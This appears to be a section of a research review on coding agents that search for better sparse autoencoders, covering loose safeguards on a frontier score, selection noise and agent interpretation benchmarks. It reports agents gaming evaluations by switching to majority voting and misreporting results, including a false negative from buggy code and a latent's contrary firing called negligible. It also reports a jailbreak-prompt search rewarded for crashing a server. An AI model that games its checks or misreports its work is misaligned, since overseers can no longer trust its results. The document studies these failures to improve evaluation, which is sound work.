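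Claude also misinterpreted some of its own experiments. In one round, a bug kept the code from testing the proposed idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea did not work. Claude found the problem and repeated the experiment only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. In a loop like this, the agent reads reports from earlier rounds, so a false negative can keep it from trying a good idea again. Claude also tended to build on its first successes, and Chanin had to push it toward different approaches.

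### A search on the frontier itself

*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti et al., 2026) describes a system from Sakana AI that runs research projects with coding agents. In each cycle, one agent writes a hypothesis and a plan, and another implements and tests the plan. The system keeps a new program only if it scores higher than the previous best. At the end, agents run further experiments on the best program and write a paper.

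One of the system's test tasks is to improve SAEs, and its stated primary objective is a better sparsity-reconstruction frontier on held-out data. The agents start from a TopK SAE and can change the encoder, the loss and almost everything else about training. Each candidate trains on activations from Pythia 160M and an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, at L0 targets of 32 and 128. The score is

$$\text{score} = \min_{m}\ \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \log \frac{\text{NMSE}^{\text{ref}}_{m,t}}{\text{NMSE}_{m,t}}$$

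Here $m$ is the language model, $T$ contains the two L0 targets, NMSE is the candidate's normalized squared error, and the reference is the better of a TopK and a BatchTopK SAE trained on the same data. An SAE with half the reference's error in every case scores 0.69.

The task's designers knew that this score could mislead. They required improvements to preserve the language model's behaviour, use more than a small fixed subset of latents and hold for both models. A candidate that breaks one of the rules on validity gets a score of −100. The safeguards would stop some failures, but they leave most of the known ones untouched:

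| Safeguard | What it would catch | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Average L0 at most 5% above the target | better reconstruction from many more active latents | dense latents, absorption |
| At least 5% of latents in use | collapse onto a few latents | thousands of dead latents |
| Loss recovered within 0.02 of the better reference | reconstructions that badly damage the model's predictions | splitting, absorption, blending |
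| Lower of the two models' scores counts | a design that works on only one model | failures common to both models |
| Resetting the learned weights must change the output | an SAE whose output does not depend on training | latents for single tokens |

An autoencoder with the default 4,096 latents could have 3,891 dead ones without breaking the 5 percent rule. At an L0 of 128, the remaining 205 would each fire on 62 percent of tokens on average. The rule therefore excludes only autoencoders in which nearly all latents are dead and the rest fire very often.

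The limit on loss recovered is also loose. If a language model's loss were 2.0 normally and 12.0 with zeroed activations, a difference of 0.02 would allow the candidate's loss to be 0.2 higher than the reference SAE's. Even a stricter limit would not stop absorption, because the specific latent still supplies the direction that the general one leaves out.

Testing on two language models helps limit overfitting, and taking the lower score prevents a large gain on one from hiding a loss on the other. But adding a second model gives the agent no reason to avoid absorption, because absorption appeared in every language-model SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested.

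Agents may also be able to exploit the dictionary's width. The instructions give 4,096 latents as the default but limit the encoder's intermediate width to 16,384, which seems to allow a dictionary four times as wide. If so, an agent could improve its scores by splitting features.

The task explicitly excludes absorption, auto-interpretability and RAVEL. A final evaluation retrains the chosen SAE on new data with two seeds and adds sparse probing and TPP, but the instructions set no minimum score for either. The instructions also forbid the agents from claiming that the latents are interpretable or stable, which limits the paper's claims but doesn't affect which SAE wins.

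### What the frontier search produced

Fourteen combinations of language model and coding software ran the task, each with a budget of 20 ideas. Lange and colleagues describe the run whose paper an AI reviewer rated highest. The agent in that run, which used Claude Opus 5, replaced the one-step TopK encoder with two rounds that encode what remains unexplained, followed by four learned refinement steps. It kept the number of active latents within the limit and added losses on the intermediate reconstructions.

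On held-out data, the new SAE's squared error was 28.8 to 53.8 percent lower than that of the reference SAEs. For a reference SAE with an explained variance of 0.75, this would mean an increase to between 0.82 and 0.88. The new SAE took about 40 times as long to fit and did worse on the test of targeted feature perturbation. Lange and colleagues conclude that the better reconstruction does not establish that the SAE is more interpretable, and they cite this run as an example of a single objective hiding a trade-off.

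This is the most direct evidence so far of what an agent does with the frontier score. The agent made the encoder more expressive, as choosing Matching Pursuit or adding LISTA rounds would also do. It used six rounds in total, whereas one correction was best in Chanin's search, which optimized for F1. The task limits an encoder to 32 operations, and each round of refinement needs about five, so the limit may have stopped the agent from adding more.

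The drop on the perturbation test (TPP) is weaker evidence that the latents deteriorated, because Chanin's audit found that TPP was very noisy and did not track the true features on synthetic data. Deterioration is still plausible because stronger encoders in SynthSAEBench explained more variance but tracked the features less well. A test of absorption, or of F1 on labelled concepts, would have been more informative.

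Some of the gain may also have come from extra computation, because the references trained on the same number of tokens but spent far less time on each one. Training was also short, at about one million tokens per SAE during the search and two million in the final evaluation. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on 10 billion tokens before the share of unstable latents settled, so the result doesn't show which design would be best after full training. The highlighted run also isn't necessarily typical of the fourteen.

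An AI reviewer would probably not have corrected the search, because papers with better numerical results tended to get higher ratings on four of the five tasks, including the SAE task. Lange and colleagues also warn that such ratings can be overfitted like any other metric.

On a separate task, training a language model to solve mathematics problems, some agents raised their scores by changing the evaluation. The baseline gave one answer per problem, but in two of three runs with one coding tool, the agent switched to a majority vote over several answers, which raised the measured accuracy without improving training. Neither the evaluator nor the system's written checks detected this, and the researchers found it in a manual audit. Agents have less opportunity to do this on the SAE task because they never receive the held-out activations during training and a separate evaluator runs a frozen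 copy of the encoder. However, an agent can still raise its score by improving reconstruction without making the latents more faithful.

### How selection turns noise into progress

The more designs an agent tests, the more luck can inflate the top score. If $n$ equally good candidates have independent scores with normally distributed noise, the best one is expected to exceed the average by

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

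standard deviations, where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the normal density and cumulative distribution. This is about 1.9 for 20 candidates, 2.5 for 100 and 3.5 for 2,500.

In practice, candidates differ in quality too. Suppose their true scores on a probing test have a standard deviation of 0.003, while noise adds one of 0.009, about the figure for repeated evaluations of one-latent sparse probing. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of

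$$\sqrt{0.003^2 + 0.009^2} \approx 0.0095$$

The best of 100 candidates will score about 0.024 better than average. True differences account for only a tenth of the variance in scores, so the winner's expected advantage on a retest is 0.0024. Averaging nine independent evaluations of each candidate would cut the noise to 0.003 and raise the winner's expected true advantage to 0.0053.

A lucky record also makes it harder to recognize later improvements. Suppose the record on this test is the best score from 100 equally good designs. A new design that is truly better by 0.009, one standard deviation of the noise, would beat that record on a single evaluation only about 7 percent of the time. An agent that accepts only changes that set a new record would therefore reject most improvements of this size.

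*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports this problem in a search for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly modifies the best programs found so far. One run tested about 2,500 probe designs. The researchers attribute much of a large early improvement to "climbing randomness", meaning that some random seeds happened to produce good validation scores. The winning designs improved less on test data than on validation data. The researchers reduced the noise by training each design with several seeds.

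But the search did find better probes. Test error fell from 3.53 percent with the starting design to 2.87 percent with an early AlphaEvolve program and 2.53 percent with the final one. In a separate experiment, the choice of design affected test loss far more than the choice of seed. Training each design with 100 seeds and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss lowered the test loss by a median of only 0.003 compared with the median seed. The best design had a test loss of 0.025 with its median seed, compared with 0.064 for a simple linear probe.

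Another AlphaEvolve search in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* looked for prompts that would get past safeguards. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success, and some of the winning prompts were so long that they crashed the server. Counting missing responses as failures reduced the problem. Because such surprises were common, the researchers recommend starting with small searches and tracking metrics that the system is not optimizing.

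The frontier score is less noisy than most measures of latent quality. Explained variance hardly changed between training seeds in Chanin's audit, and chance can't plausibly explain the error reductions that Lange and colleagues report. This precision makes the score easy to optimize, even when it favours the wrong SAE.

### Agents searching a fixed SAE

Agents could also inspect the SAEs that a search produces, which would require finding the latents that represent particular concepts. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill in ten agents, using existing SAEs with 131,072 latents each, trained on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. In each of 20 tasks, the agent had to find the latent that best represented a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filings. It wrote its own test sentences, saw which latents fired and submitted one latent. The agents did not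 change the SAEs, so these results concern how well agents interpret latents, not how well they optimize SAEs.

The researchers compared each latent an agent chose with a reference latent that people had selected. One score measured how well the latent distinguished texts about the concept from similar or unrelated ones. The best agent scored 92.91 out of 100 and the reference latents 98.92. A second score measured how much adding the latent's direction moved the model's answers toward the concept, compared with no intervention and with adding a random direction. On this score, the best agent got 31.47 and the reference latents 57.75.

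The gap in steering may be partly because some of the references came from public presets for steering. The references also used fixed steering strengths, while the evaluator adjusted the strength for other latents to avoid incoherent text. Still, the results agree with Wang and colleagues' finding that interpretability is only weakly related to steering performance.

Some agents designed good tests. Searching for a cat latent, Claude Opus 5 found one that fired at 33 on sentences about cats, but at 44 on "Copycat killer" and 25 on "Catalytic converter". It correctly rejected this latent because it detected the letters "cat". But when searching for a Portuguese latent, Claude Opus 5 submitted one that fired at 4.50 on an English translation and only 3.81 on the Portuguese original. GLM-5.2 chose a latent for clinical symptoms that fired at 70 on a medical history with no symptoms, and described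 this response as negligible in its report.

These agents had collected the evidence against their choices but misread it, much as Claude misread its failed experiment on SynthSAEBench. Evaluators who rely on an agent to check for absorption or blending should therefore examine its measurements as well as its conclusion.

Tan and colleagues also found that the agents' own tests could miss gaps in what a latent detects. Three of the latents submitted for Portuguese didn't fire on an ordinary Portuguese sentence about rain but did fire on an English warranty statement. Their recall was poor on new text. Absorption would look the same to someone using a latent as a monitor, but the benchmark doesn't establish whether it caused these gaps.

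### Search without training

None of the SAE searches above changed the agent's weights. No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on SAE metrics with reinforcement learning. The evidence therefore covers only what agents select during a search, and it is unknown whether training on these scores would create lasting habits.

Related work suggests that such training is feasible. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that edits language-model training code, rewarding it according to how well the resulting model predicts held-out text. The agent outperformed human experts and simpler language-model searches on a small benchmark. The same method could have worse side effects when applied to SAEs, because reconstruction is only a proxy for what researchers want from an SAE, while prediction is close to what they want from a language model.

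*Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes a search that scores regression models partly on interpretability tests. The prompt tells the coding agent not to memorize and recite the test answers. This instruction doesn't remove the incentive to do so, and hidden tests would be a stronger safeguard.

To test whether training creates habits, researchers could train one agent on explained variance at a fixed L0 and another on F1 with known features, then ask both to build an SAE for an unfamiliar language model without giving them a score. If the first agent's SAEs showed more absorption and blending than the second's at the same width and L0, the effect would have carried over from training. Giving the same task to a third agent without this training would show how much absorption and blending occurs anyway.
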